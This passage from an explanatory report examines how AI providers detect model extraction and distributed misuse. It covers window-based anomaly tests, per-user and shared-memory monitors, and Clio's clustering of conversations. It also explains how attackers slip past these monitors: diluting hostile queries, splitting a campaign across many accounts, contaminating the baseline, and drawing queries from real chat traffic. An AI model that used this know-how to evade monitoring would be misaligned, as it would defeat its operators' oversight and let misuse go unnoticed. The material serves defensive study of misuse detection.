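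The drop in alerts could mean that the detector is much better or just much less sensitive. In the first invented example, the detector raised 278 alarms and caught 80 of 100 attacks. If a new version halved the alarms to 139 and still caught all 80 attacks, precision would rise from 29 to 58 per cent. If it cut real and false alarms in equal proportion, precision would stay at 29 per cent and it would catch only 40 attacks. AWS says the new alerts are more likely to be real attacks, which would rule out the second case, but it doesn't publish the counts.

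False alarms are evidently still a burden. In June 2026 Amazon released a preview of its AI investigations, which AWS's *Amazon GuardDuty AI-powered investigations accelerate threat response (Preview)* (2026) describes as a way to separate true threats from benign findings and reduce "alert fatigue". In September Amazon added a library of optional rules for actions that are routine in one account and suspicious in another. Before turning on alerts, customers can run these rules in a trial mode that counts how often they would fire, according to IAMTrail. A customer could estimate the precision of the baseline findings by investigating every alert for a few months. To estimate the detection rate, it would have to stage enough thefts of its own keys to get a reliable figure.

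## Comparing a window of requests with normal traffic

An account opened to copy a model has no history of legitimate use to serve as a baseline, so an operator has to compare its requests with other users'. One way is to collect a window of requests, from one account or many, and check whether the window as a whole looks like normal traffic.

A window of requests can differ detectably from normal traffic even when no single request stands out. Suppose that maths problems make up 10 per cent of ordinary requests to a service, and 13 per cent of a window in which someone is collecting maths answers. A single maths problem is weak evidence of collection, with a likelihood ratio of only 1.3. But 1,000 ordinary requests should contain about 100 maths problems, with a standard deviation of 9.5, so a window with 130 is more than three standard deviations above the mean. If requests are independent,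 roughly one ordinary window in a thousand would contain that many by chance.

Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, show the same effect with queries from published extraction methods. They first scored queries one at a time. DATE, a neural network trained to notice unusual text, scored 49.5 at ranking attack queries above harmless ones, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a query lies from the centre of the harmless ones while allowing for their spread, scored 70.1. They then averaged such scores over windows of 1,500 queries. When every query in a window came from an attacker, DATE flagged 99.3 per cent of windows and Mahalanobis distance flagged all of them, but each also flagged more than 12 per cent of harmless windows.

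### Early detectors for simpler models

Researchers first tried judging queries together on much simpler models. In *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm*, Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues (2017) estimated how much of a decision tree (a model that answers through a series of simple tests) a user or group of users could have reconstructed from the answers received so far.

In *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2019) measured the distances between the images one client sent to an image classifier. For each new image, their detector finds the most similar earlier image that the model put in the same class and records the distance between the two. After 100 images, it tests whether these distances follow a bell curve. They expected honest clients' distances to follow one because the images vary naturally. The extraction attacks of the time altered a few real images in steps of a controlled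 size, so their distances clustered around a few values.

On a model that reads handwritten digits, PRADA caught two attacks within 140 queries and a third after 5,560, with no false alarms. For traffic signs, a threshold strict enough to catch every attack also produced many false alarms when the client was a simulated car photographing the same sign repeatedly as it approached. The car's pictures were closely related, and the test could not distinguish them from an attacker's queries.

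SEAT, published in 2021, counts pairs of similar queries from the same account. Liu and colleagues write that its developers reported flagging fewer than 0.05 per cent of harmless accounts on 13 sets of images. *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes VarDetect, which keeps each user's latest 100 images and compares them with the model's training images. It compares compressed representations of the images, learned by a variational autoencoder, the kind of network that GuardDuty's 2021 detector uses. On three image tasks, a suitable threshold separated all three kinds of attacker from honest users.

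VarDetect relies on the operator knowing what honest users will send. Everyone who uses a traffic-sign classifier should be sending traffic signs, so the classifier's training data represents normal use fairly well. A general language model has no expected input of this kind, so its operator has to learn what is normal from past requests.

The older detectors also transfer badly to text. Liu and colleagues ran PRADA in its original form on text queries, and it raised alarms on 51.6 per cent of harmless users and 49.0 per cent of attackers. The likelihood ratio was 0.95, so an alarm was slightly more likely for a harmless user than for an attacker. SEAT was hardly better, flagging 14.3 per cent of harmless users and 15.0 per cent of attackers. Liu and colleagues attribute PRADA's failure to its assumption about distances, which doesn't hold when the queries are sentences instead of images.

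### Maximum mean discrepancy

Their own detector assumes nothing about the shape of normal traffic. It embeds each request with a small off-the-shelf model, then compares the window with an equal number of past requests that the operator believes are harmless. Like VarDetect, it uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a general statistic for judging whether two samples come from the same source.

The calculation starts with a kernel, a formula that converts the distance between two embeddings into a similarity between 0 and 1:

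k(a, b) = exp(−d² ÷ 2σ²)

Here *d* is the distance between requests *a* and *b*, and σ is a width that determines how quickly similarity fades. Similarity is 1 for identical requests, 0.61 for requests one width apart, and about 0.01 for requests three widths apart. Liu and colleagues average the results for four widths, all based on the typical distance between harmless requests, so that the outcome depends less on any one width.

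If the *x*s are the requests in the window and the *y*s are those in the normal batch, the squared discrepancy is:

MMD² = mean k(x, x′) + mean k(y, y′) − 2 × mean k(x, y)

The term with two *x*s is the average similarity between different requests within the window, and the term with two *y*s is the same average within the normal batch. The last term is the average similarity between a request in the window and one in the normal batch. If both batches contain the same kind of traffic, requests resemble the other batch as much as their own, and the terms cancel except for random variation. If the window contains something different, the similarity within the batches exceeds the similarity between them, and the result is positive.

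In an invented service, half the requests concern invoices and half concern emails. Two requests on the same subject have a similarity of 0.8, and two on different subjects have a similarity of 0.2. In normal traffic, half of all pairs share a subject, so the average similarity is 0.5. Then somebody starts sending maths problems. The table shows the calculation for several mixtures of requests, ignoring random variation.

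| Window | Within window | Within normal batch | Between the two | MMD² |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Normal traffic only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 5% maths | 0.47225 | 0.5 | 0.485 | 0.00225 |
| 10% maths | 0.449 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.009 |
| 50% maths | 0.425 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.225 |
| Maths only | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The operator also needs a threshold, since two harmless batches never match exactly. Liu and colleagues compare 1,000 pairs of harmless batches with each other and set the threshold so that 95 per cent of the results fall below it. This step needs no examples of attacks, so the detector could in principle flag an extraction method that nobody has described.

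A threshold chosen this way should flag about 5 per cent of harmless windows, but the reported false-positive rate is 0.3 per cent. This seems to be because the threshold is based on comparisons between single pairs of batches, whereas the detector compares each window with 20 harmless batches and averages the results. Averaging removes most of the variation caused by the choice of reference batch, but the threshold still allows for that variation. When Liu and colleagues used a single reference batch, the false-positive rate was 5.3 per cent, close to the expected 5 per cent. With five batches, it fell to 0.3 per cent.

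### Why dilution hurts

In the table, cutting the share of maths problems from 100 to 5 per cent reduces MMD² from 0.9 to 0.00225, a factor of 400. The fall is so steep because MMD² is a squared distance. The kernel in effect assigns each request a point in an abstract space, and MMD² is the squared distance between the average points of the two batches. Let *b* be the average point of normal traffic, *a* the average point of attack traffic and ρ (rho) the hostile share of the window. The window's average point is then (1 − ρ)*b* + ρ*a*, and its squared distance from normal is:

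‖(1 − ρ)b + ρa − b‖² = ρ² × ‖a − b‖²

When attacks make up 10 per cent of the requests in a window, the signal is a hundredth of what it would be if every request were an attack, and at 5 per cent it is one four-hundredth.

Whether the detector can pick out a signal that small depends on how much harmless windows vary by chance. The average point of *n* requests typically differs from the true average by a distance proportional to 1/√*n*, so the squared distance varies roughly in proportion to 1/*n*. The ratio of the signal to this chance variation is therefore proportional to ρ²*n*. If the hostile share ρ halves, the operator needs a window four times as large to have the same chance of detecting it.

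Liu and colleagues tested window sizes on five of their datasets, and the results follow this pattern.

| Requests in window | Hostile share | Hostile requests | ρ²n | Detection rate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 5% | 5 | 0.25 | 1.2% |
| 100 | 10% | 10 | 1 | 4.8% |
| 1,500 | 5% | 75 | 3.75 | 74.4% |
| 1,500 | 10% | 150 | 15 | 93.6% |

With a window of 100 requests, the detector is close to useless at either share. The false-positive rate stayed between 0 and 1.2 per cent across the window sizes tested, so the larger windows did not gain their extra detections by flagging traffic indiscriminately.

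The same rule gives a rough window size for very diluted campaigns. If only 1 per cent of requests are hostile, ρ²*n* reaches 15 at 150,000 requests. A large service could fill that window quickly, but the rule assumes that harmless traffic varies only by chance. If ordinary customers' interests also shift from day to day, a larger window doesn't average that shift away.

### The test on fourteen pairs

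The main experiment used 14 pairs of data, each with attack queries from a published extraction method and harmless queries to hide them among. In one pair, the attacker asks medical questions, and the harmless queries are medical questions that people asked a chatbot. In another, the attacker wraps reading-comprehension questions in a fixed template, and the harmless queries are the same kind of question without the template. The other 12 pairs use attack text derived from Wikipedia. Their harmless text includes film reviews, news stories, hate-speech data and reading-comprehension questions.

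For each pair, Liu and colleagues put 80 per cent of the harmless queries in a reference pool and kept the rest for testing. They built windows of 1,500 queries, varying the share of hostile queries from zero to 100 per cent, with 50 windows for each share. They repeated everything with three random seeds (starting points for the random draws).

They also adapted six rival methods to the same embeddings and windows: PRADA, SEAT, DATE, Mahalanobis distance, CAP and pseudo-class energy. CAP measures how widely the queries range, and pseudo-class energy measures how well they fit clusters of harmless queries. The table gives the average results as percentages.

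| Method | False-positive rate | 5% hostile | 10% hostile | 25% hostile | 50% hostile | All hostile |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MMD | 0.3 | 59.0 | 93.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 14.2 | 70.5 | 83.2 | 91.9 | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| SEAT | 13.6 | 31.7 | 64.5 | 93.2 | 97.9 | 100.0 |
| DATE | 12.5 | 39.7 | 56.7 | 86.1 | 95.0 | 99.3 |
| Pseudo-class energy | 14.3 | 54.0 | 66.7 | 74.5 | 78.8 | 78.6 |
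| CAP | 16.8 | 26.4 | 34.8 | 61.9 | 86.0 | 95.4 |
| PRADA | 7.3 | 18.9 | 25.4 | 58.2 | 66.3 | 77.8 |

At shares of 10, 25 and 50 per cent, MMD catches more attacks than any other method and raises far fewer false alarms. Making the other methods strict enough to match its false-positive rate could only lower their detection rates, so MMD would still lead. The comparison at 5 per cent is less clear, because Mahalanobis distance catches more attacks but also flags one harmless window in seven, and the table doesn't show its detection rate at MMD's false-positive rate of 0.3 per cent. On the five datasets used for the window-size test, lowering MMD's threshold from the 95th to the 90th percentile raised detection at the 5 per cent share from 74.4 to 83.6 per cent and the false-positive rate from zero to 1.6 per cent.

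Detection rates varied widely between pairs. At a hostile share of 5 per cent, MMD caught every window in two pairs and only 4 per cent of windows in two others. At 10 per cent, it caught at least 99 per cent in 12 pairs, but only 60.7 and 51.3 per cent in the remaining two, which were also the worst at 5 per cent. In both, the attacker sends Wikipedia sentences to a model whose honest users send reading-comprehension questions, many of them about Wikipedia articles. The distance between *a* and *b* is therefore small even before dilution reduces it. One of the two easiest pairs is the one with the fixed template, where a window of 1,500 with a 5 per cent hostile share contains 75 near-identical openings, which are easy to detect.

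The results at the 5 per cent share also depend heavily on chance. For the medical pair, the detection rate averaged 46.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 37 points across the three seeds. An operator with that kind of traffic might catch most such windows or hardly any, depending on which harmless queries were in the reference pool and the windows. The embedding model matters too. Over all 14 pairs, five models gave detection rates from 52.0 to 72.1 per cent at this share, with false-positive rates of 0.3 to 1.7 per cent.

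In a separate test, an attacker who adapted to the detector was somewhat harder to catch at the 5 per cent share but got a worse copy of the model.

### Attack queries in the baseline

The detector needs a harmless reference pool, but an operator can't be sure that the pool is harmless. Liu and colleagues mixed attack queries into the pool, recalculated the threshold and reran the test with one seed.

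| Attack queries in baseline | Harmless windows flagged | 5% hostile windows flagged | 10% hostile windows flagged |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% |
| 5% | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0.0% |

The dilution argument explains the seemingly erratic results in the bottom two rows. If a share *c* of the baseline is hostile, its average point also moves towards the attack, and the signal becomes (ρ − *c*)² × ‖*a* − *b*‖². Only the size of the difference between the two shares matters. With 5 per cent contamination, a 5 per cent hostile window matches the baseline and passes. A harmless window differs from this baseline by five percentage points, as a 5 per cent hostile window does from a clean one, and the detector flags the two at similar rates, 62.7 and 59.7 per cent respectively. With 10 per cent contamination, it flags nearly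 every harmless window and no window that is 10 per cent hostile.

Contamination of a shared baseline is worse than contamination of one account's profile, which mostly hides the thief, because it also makes honest traffic look anomalous. An operator that built its baseline in the middle of a long campaign might get its first alarms on the day the campaign stops. Windows made up entirely of attack queries still raised an alarm every time, because even when 10 per cent of the baseline is attack queries, the window's share is 90 percentage points higher.

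At 1 per cent contamination, the false-positive rate does not change and the only large loss is at the 5 per cent share. The baseline can therefore contain a little contamination, but it must be much cleaner than the traffic the operator hopes to flag. Liu and colleagues recommend starting from a trusted set of requests and controlling what enters it later. This protects against contamination, but a trusted set that rarely changes will become out of date.

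### Random samples and real weeks

A false-positive rate of 0.3 per cent is about six of the 2,100 harmless windows in the main experiment. These windows are weaker evidence than 2,100 independent ones would be, because they are all drawn at random from eight collections of text, and windows from the same collection resemble each other. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) similarly notes that if a test on real logs gives no false alarms in 960 windows, but those windows come from only 24 different weeks, the true rate could be as high as 12 per cent.

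Drawing windows at random also makes the experiment much easier than real traffic. A harmless window in the experiment has the same mix of subjects as the baseline, apart from chance, whereas real customers specialise. In the invented service with invoices and emails, an honest firm that sends only invoices would produce an MMD² of 0.3, more than 130 times the score of a window that is 5 per cent maths. An operator that compared each account with the whole service's traffic would flag almost every specialised business. Comparing each account with its own past avoids this problem but misses accounts opened for extraction.

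The collections are also narrow. Wikipedia text should be easy to detect in the traffic of a service that normally receives only film reviews, but harder to detect in that of a general chatbot, which normally receives film reviews, encyclopedia text and much else. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not cover long conversations, requests that use tools or the full variety of commercial traffic.

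Khilar ran the same MMD test on WildChat, a public record of conversations with ChatGPT, using whole weeks in their original order. The test treated each IP address as an account. In 24 test weeks, Khilar replaced 50 of the harmless accounts with attackers, each sending about as many requests as a typical user. The threshold should have produced false alarms in 1 per cent of harmless weeks, but it produced them in 11.6 per cent.

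Detection also fell. The test caught 60 per cent of campaigns that used a set of generated maths problems, 32 per cent of those that used generated programming tasks and 1 per cent of those that used a broad mixture of instructions. Attackers made up at least 14 per cent of the accounts, and Liu and colleagues' figures suggested that the test would catch nearly all such campaigns. The two experiments aren't strictly comparable, because Khilar aimed for a stricter threshold and counted a campaign as caught only if the alarm went off with it and not without it. But a better-chosen threshold would not have closed the gap, since the test still caught only 58 per cent of the maths campaigns when Khilar set the threshold with hindsight to give exactly 1 per cent false alarms.

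The comparison is difficult partly because normal traffic drifts as people ask about different things from month to month. Khilar found that thresholds set using early weeks raised alarms in 12 per cent of later harmless weeks. It is also difficult because honest users often behave alike. A homework deadline can send hundreds of students to the same problems, and a company may run one script from several accounts. The earlier calculation, in which 130 maths problems would turn up by chance once in a thousand windows, assumed that requests are independent, which isn't true when students share the same homework.

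The harmless traffic that is hardest to distinguish from extraction probably comes from customers testing the model. Companies often compare models by running a standard set of questions through each, which involves sending many similar questions and saving the answers, as extraction does. When Khilar simulated 3 or 10 accounts working through a well-known maths test, Khilar's own detector raised an alarm in about 80 per cent of weeks, as often as it did for extraction. Both the maths test and the extraction campaign shift the subject of the traffic, and both detectors measure only that shift.

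Some extraction attacks barely shift the traffic. In *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, a later benchmark that shares two authors with the June paper, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested MMD and SEAT on batches of 50 queries. Both methods detected an attack that generates its questions from templates and follow-ups, but neither could reliably distinguish harmless traffic from an attack that took its queries from a fixed pool of real chat requests and standard test questions. The likely reason is that these queries were too similar to ordinary ones. The small batches don't fully explain the result, because if all 50 queries are hostile, ρ²*n* is 50, more than three times the value at which MMD caught over 90 per cent of windows in the June experiment.

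Even where the detector works well, a window of 1,500 requests can take days to fill. The thief in Google's million-dollar case would have filled one in about a minute and a half, but the accounting firm, at 300 invoices a day, would need five days. Many small customers would never fill one. An operator can pool accounts to fill windows faster, and would have to do so to detect real campaigns that spread their requests over thousands of accounts. But pooling again dilutes hostile requests with innocent ones, and an alarm on a pooled window doesn't identify the accounts responsible. If 10 per cent of the window is hostile, the operator has to find 150 hostile requests among 1,350 innocent ones.

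## Linking weak signals across conversations and accounts

One way to narrow that search is to look for mildly suspicious requests that are related to one another. A content classifier can't do this across conversations, because it classifies each one separately. Consider the earlier fraud example of someone asking for a web form, a payment reminder and a list of a bank's branches. Suppose each request is twice as common among fraudsters as among honest users, a likelihood ratio of 2. If one account sends all three and the requests are independent, the combined ratio is 8. If three accounts send one each, the ratio for each account is only 2.

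A stateful monitor, which keeps earlier requests and uses them to judge the current one, can in principle reconnect the three requests, but it has to work out which requests belong together. If a service receives 1,000 web forms, 1,000 reminders and 1,000 branch lists in a day, there are a billion ways to pick one of each. Almost all of these trios combine requests from unrelated people, so a ratio of 8 for an arbitrary trio is useless as evidence.

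The monitor adds up mild suspicion across related requests. This is not anomaly detection in the strict sense, because the requests need not be rare or differ from anyone's baseline. A campaign made up of common programming questions may accumulate suspicion without being anomalous. An account that suddenly asks for Icelandic poetry all day is anomalous, but it accumulates no suspicion.

### Memory for each user

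The simplest way to link requests is to group them by user. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) measured how much this helps. They generated hard questions in biology and cybersecurity that well-guarded models refuse to answer, then derived innocent-looking questions from them to use as hostile prompts. The harmless prompts were similar fragments of questions that models answer readily. A detector had to tell the two apart, which is difficult because both sound like ordinary science.

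The detectors were scored by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random hostile prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. Llama Guard 3, a content classifier made by Meta, judged one prompt at a time and scored 0.60 on the fragments and 0.71 on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. After further training on a fifth of the test prompts, it scored 0.76 on the fragments and 0.89 on the jailbreaks. That training gave the defender an unusual advantage, since few operators have labelled samples of the attack they are trying to catch.

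Brown and colleagues then modified the detector to keep up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts, however old. A language model read the list and labelled the user harmful or harmless. Keeping only the latest prompts had worked less well, because a busy user's new prompts soon displaced older evidence.

The simulated users had histories of 10 to 400 prompts. With the retrained Llama Guard, memory raised the AUC only from 0.76 on single prompts to 0.79 on histories. With Llama 3 70B, a much larger general model, the AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86, presumably because the larger model could work out what a list of questions had in common. But false positives rose considerably when hostile prompts made up a small share of a user's history.

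The benchmark is also small. Only 50 biology questions, about 1 per cent of the 4,800 candidates, passed the filtering, along with some cybersecurity questions. The defence assumes the operator can trace all of an attacker's requests to one user. If the requests come from 30 accounts that the operator can't connect, each account's memory may contain only one mildly suspicious prompt.

### Memory shared across accounts

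*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav et al., 2026) describes a monitor that groups requests by content, regardless of which account sent them. The research was prompted partly by an espionage campaign in which attackers had split their work into innocent-looking tasks. The monitor works online, meaning it can refuse a request as it arrives.

The method starts with an ordinary monitor: GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, reads the request and the conversation so far and gives the request a suspicion score between 0 and 1. This is usually enough for attacks that stay within one conversation. Brown and colleagues say it identifies essentially all of them at a false-positive rate of 5 per cent per session.

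The system then turns the conversation into an embedding and looks for the nearest cluster, a group of earlier conversations with similar content. Each cluster has a centre, which is roughly the average of its members' embeddings. If *e* is the new embedding and *c* is a centre, then:

similarity = e · c = e₁c₁ + e₂c₂ + e₃c₃ + …

The new conversation joins the cluster it is most similar to, and that cluster's centre shifts slightly towards the conversation. If the highest similarity is below a set level, the conversation starts a new cluster instead.

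Comparing each new request only with cluster centres saves a great deal of computation. One of the test streams contained 27,200 harmless conversations. If they formed 500 clusters (an invented number), a new request would need 500 comparisons instead of 27,200. Regrouping everything from scratch would involve about 370 million pairs for every request.

Each cluster stores its suspicious conversations with their scores, removes duplicates and sorts the rest from most to least suspicious. The monitor adds up the highest few scores. If the total passes a threshold and enough of the scores pass a minimum, the monitor calls a language model to review the evidence. It also calls the model when a request's own score is high but not high enough for an outright refusal.

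The next table shows the cluster total rule with invented settings, which require five scores of at least 0.4 each and a total of at least 2.5.

| Subject of the cluster | Five highest scores | Total | Does the total trigger a review? |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Web design | 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.7 | No |
| Office passwords | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.2 | No |
| One company's servers | 0.6, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.4 | 2.6 | Yes |

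The most suspicious single request is in the password cluster, but the requests near it don't add to the suspicion. No request in the server cluster scores above 0.6, and an ordinary monitor strict enough to refuse all five requests there would also refuse many innocent people.

In the review, GPT-4.1 mini reads the current request alongside the most suspicious stored conversations, each labelled with its session, and decides whether to allow or refuse the request. Its instructions are to give more weight to evidence from several sessions than to repetition within one, to treat the scores as hints, and not to refuse a request merely because it mentions vulnerabilities or security competitions.

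Six people spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor, and they could see all of its scores and clusters. They found that related requests sometimes landed in neighbouring clusters, so the final version checks several clusters for each request. They also found that ambiguous examples stayed in memory too long and caused false alarms, so the monitor now removes duplicates and shows the reviewing model only the most suspicious entries.

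Grouping by content still depends on the parts of a campaign resembling one another. Brown and colleagues expect the method to help when those parts leave enough repeated, related evidence. The parts of the hypothetical fraud might not leave enough, since a web form and a list of bank branches have little in common.

### Results in simulated traffic

The test used 50 attacks on security exercises, with each attack spread over many conversations. Some of these exercises come from competitions in which people break into practice systems. The test's policy treated the exercises as forbidden, though Brown and colleagues say they don't mean that real services should refuse them. They mixed the hostile conversations with 10 or 100 times as many harmless ones, recorded from coding agents and web chats, and repeated the test five times with new samples of harmless traffic.

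A campaign counted as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests. The false-positive rate was the share of harmless conversations with at least one refusal. Both monitors used the same model and safety instructions, so the main difference between them was the shared memory.

| Harmless conversations per hostile one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | False-positive rate |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
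| 10 | Shared memory | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Shared memory | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Shared memory | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 85.0% | 9.01% |

The ranges in the first row cover several settings of the monitor's thresholds. The monitors in the last two rows catch the same share of campaigns, but the ordinary one refuses more than twice as many harmless conversations. Shared memory clearly helps, but even the strictest setting in the table refuses many harmless conversations. A rate of 1.47 per cent means about 400 refusals out of 27,200.

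The size of the improvement is less certain. With 50 attacks, a gap of 11 percentage points amounts to five or six attacks, and the five repetitions varied only the harmless traffic. That traffic was mostly software repair, customer service and web browsing. It probably contained few professional security testers, whose work would be the hardest to tell apart from an attack.

The monitor also caught campaigns sooner. At a hundred to one, time to detection fell about 32 per cent, from 37.2 harmful steps to 25.4, while the share of campaigns caught rose from 68.3 to 85.0 per cent. A missed campaign counts at its full length, so some of the reduction in detection time comes from missing fewer campaigns and the rest from catching the others earlier. Both times appear to be 99th percentiles, in which case a typical detection would be quicker. Brown and colleagues say the monitor flags misuse before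 it reaches the most harmful stages, but an attacker can still accomplish a fair amount in 25 steps.

The added delay was negligible for about 99 per cent of requests, which need only the score an ordinary monitor would calculate anyway and a comparison with the cluster centres. The remaining 1 per cent or so wait for the language model to review them. If a review took five seconds, the average delay would be 0.05 seconds, but about one request in a hundred would be delayed by the full five seconds.

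Brown and colleagues report that the advantage over the ordinary monitor narrows as harmless traffic grows very large. The table doesn't show this clearly, because the gap is 6 to 12 points with ten harmless conversations per hostile one and about 11 points with a hundred, and the false-positive rates differ between the two tests. There is still good reason to expect it. Suppose one harmless request in 1,000 gets a score of 0.5 by mistake. A cluster of 1,000 harmless requests will contain about one such error, and a cluster of 10,000 about ten, twice as many as the invented rule needs for a review. The operator would have to raise the threshold, and real campaigns would then need to leave more evidence before triggering a review. A large service probably has far more than 100 harmless conversations for each hostile one, so the published figures may overstate the method's advantage there.

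### Clio: clustering after the fact

An operator that doesn't need an immediate answer can group conversations more thoroughly. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic uses to study past conversations. A model summarises each conversation, for instance by stating its topic. The system turns the summaries into embeddings and sorts them with k-means, a standard algorithm that divides points into a chosen number of clusters. Another model gives each cluster a title and a description, and analysts can browse the clusters on a map.

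Clio costs about $49 to run on 100,000 conversations. In a test on 19,476 artificial chats whose topics were known, it reconstructed the categories with 94 per cent accuracy, compared with 5 per cent for guessing.

Investigators have used Clio to find coordinated abuse that no single conversation would have revealed. In one large cluster, many accounts requested search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators found that the accounts were working together and removed the accounts. Clio also helped them find a group of accounts that used the same complicated prompt for sexual role-play, and accounts reselling access to Claude.

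The online monitor might well have missed the keyword campaign, because a request for keywords would presumably get a suspicion score near zero, and many such scores still add up to very little. The accounts stood out because so many of them were asking for the same thing, and a person looking at the cluster could see that this was odd.

These successes don't show what share of campaigns Clio finds, and Tamkin and colleagues give no detection rate for coordinated abuse. They warn that a clean result doesn't prove that abuse is absent. Because Clio identifies patterns across many conversations, it is of little use for finding a single case of extreme misuse. It also can't prevent harm that has already happened by the time someone runs it.

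When Anthropic uses Clio for research, four layers protect privacy:

- The model that summarises each conversation leaves out private information.
- Clio discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations.
- The model that describes each cluster also leaves out private information.
- A final model removes any cluster whose description still contains some.

Tamkin and colleagues checked 5,000 conversations and found no private data in the final clusters. But safety investigations drop the minimum cluster size, because a tool that discards small groups would miss a ring of six accounts. They also drop the final check, and staff can trace the results to individual accounts. Anthropic instead relies on access controls that limit the results to a small number of authorised staff.

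Even the research version may be less private than that check suggests. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio containing artificial medical chats mixed with real public ones. Knowing only a person's age, gender and one symptom, they recovered the medical history from up to 65 per cent of the targeted chats, and nearly all of their confident answers were correct. The share of vulnerable chats fell when the copy held more conversations.

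Anthropic acknowledged the risk and told Annamalai and colleagues that it was exploring better filtering and tighter access. The company has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and let three outside research groups study roughly 250,000 conversations through it, showing them only aggregated results. Anthropic also commissioned a privacy audit from Imperial College London, whose auditors could not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider an attacker with the abilities they had assumed. The two findings can both be true, because the auditors may not have tested for such an attacker.

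### The costs of shared memory

With a shared memory, one customer's request can be refused partly because of what other customers wrote. Two companies that use the same open-source program may ask similar questions about it and end up in the same cluster. If one of them is attacking other people's systems, the reviewing model will read the other's requests next to evidence of an attack. The second company would also struggle to contest a refusal, because the operator can't share the evidence without revealing another customer's conversations.

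The danger is greatest when the suspicion scores are wrong about a whole subject. Adding them up works best if errors are random, and Clio's results suggest that they aren't. Tamkin and colleagues compared Clio's clusters with the output of Anthropic's safety classifiers and found that the classifiers often wrongly flagged CV advice, security-related programming questions and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. If each question about monsters scored 0.5, five players would be enough to trigger a review under the invented rule above. The language model would probably clear them, but everyone asking about monsters might have to wait for its review.

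For this reason, among others, Anthropic did not let Clio's clusters trigger bans automatically when Tamkin and colleagues described the system. The online monitor refuses requests without a person's approval because waiting for it would usually make the refusal too late. A mistaken refusal is also easier to correct than a mistaken ban, so an operator could reasonably automate refusals and leave bans to people.

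A memory shared across accounts can also reveal what other users have sent. Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, studied a filter for an image classifier that stored a fingerprint of every user's images and rejected any new image too similar to a stored one. An outsider could tell from the rejections whether somebody else had already sent a given image. In a test with 1,000 images that users had sent and 1,000 that they had not, the outsider was right every time.

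The online monitor should leak less than this, because a refusal requires several suspicious entries in the cluster and then confirmation from the language model. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest requiring a random number of similar past queries as a possible improvement. But whenever one user's requests affect another's answers, those answers reveal some information about the first user. Keeping memories separate avoids the problem but misses an attacker with many accounts.

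The most visible drawback has been the need to store customers' data. An ordinary classifier can assess a conversation and discard it, but a stateful monitor has to keep something for later comparison. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* set a 30-day retention period for its most capable models from 9 June 2026, even for customers with zero-retention arrangements. The company explained that some attacks become visible only across multiple requests. By default, its staff can't read the stored conversations. Approved reviewers can open them in cases such as an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

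Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that Anthropic had expected the policy to be unpopular and to put business at risk, and that customers did object. In September the company announced a compromise, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* repeats that judging each interaction separately and then discarding it is not enough, but under the compromise the data is stored in cloud accounts that the customers control. The monitoring looks for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs of stolen credentials.

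The system entered public beta in November, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026). Metz explains that customers still keep prompts and answers for 30 days but hold the encryption keys themselves. Anthropic's software, run by the cloud provider, occasionally scans the data for 15 minutes at a time. If it finds a possible attack, the customer gets an alert with details about the conversations involved, and Anthropic gets an alert but no access to the conversations. Occasional scans suit slow campaigns better than fast ones, such as the two-minute burst that CrowdStrike described.

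OpenAI is testing a similar arrangement called Private Safety Processing, described in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Automated systems examine related interactions and send OpenAI only the category and severity of an alert. The customer can investigate the alert in its own records and choose whether to share them.

Both designs reduce what the AI company's staff can see, but they may also limit what the monitor can link. If a bank's conversations stay in its own storage under its own keys, software can still connect the bank's employees, agents and sessions, which should be enough to spot many stolen credentials. A campaign spread over accounts at several unrelated companies is harder to spot, because the monitor would have to combine evidence from their separate stores. Neither company explained in its announcement whether its system can do that.

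## False alarms and the rarity of attacks

Alarms are worth investigating only if a fair share of them point to real attacks. That share depends heavily on the base rate, which is the proportion of all cases that are attacks. People tend to ignore the base rate when they interpret evidence, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson illustrates it with a medical test that gives the right answer for 99 per cent of sick people and 99 per cent of healthy people. The disease affects one person in 10,000. Among a million people, 100 are sick and 99 of them test positive, but so do 9,999 of the healthy people. Someone who tests positive therefore has about a 1 per cent chance of being sick.

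### Axelsson's argument

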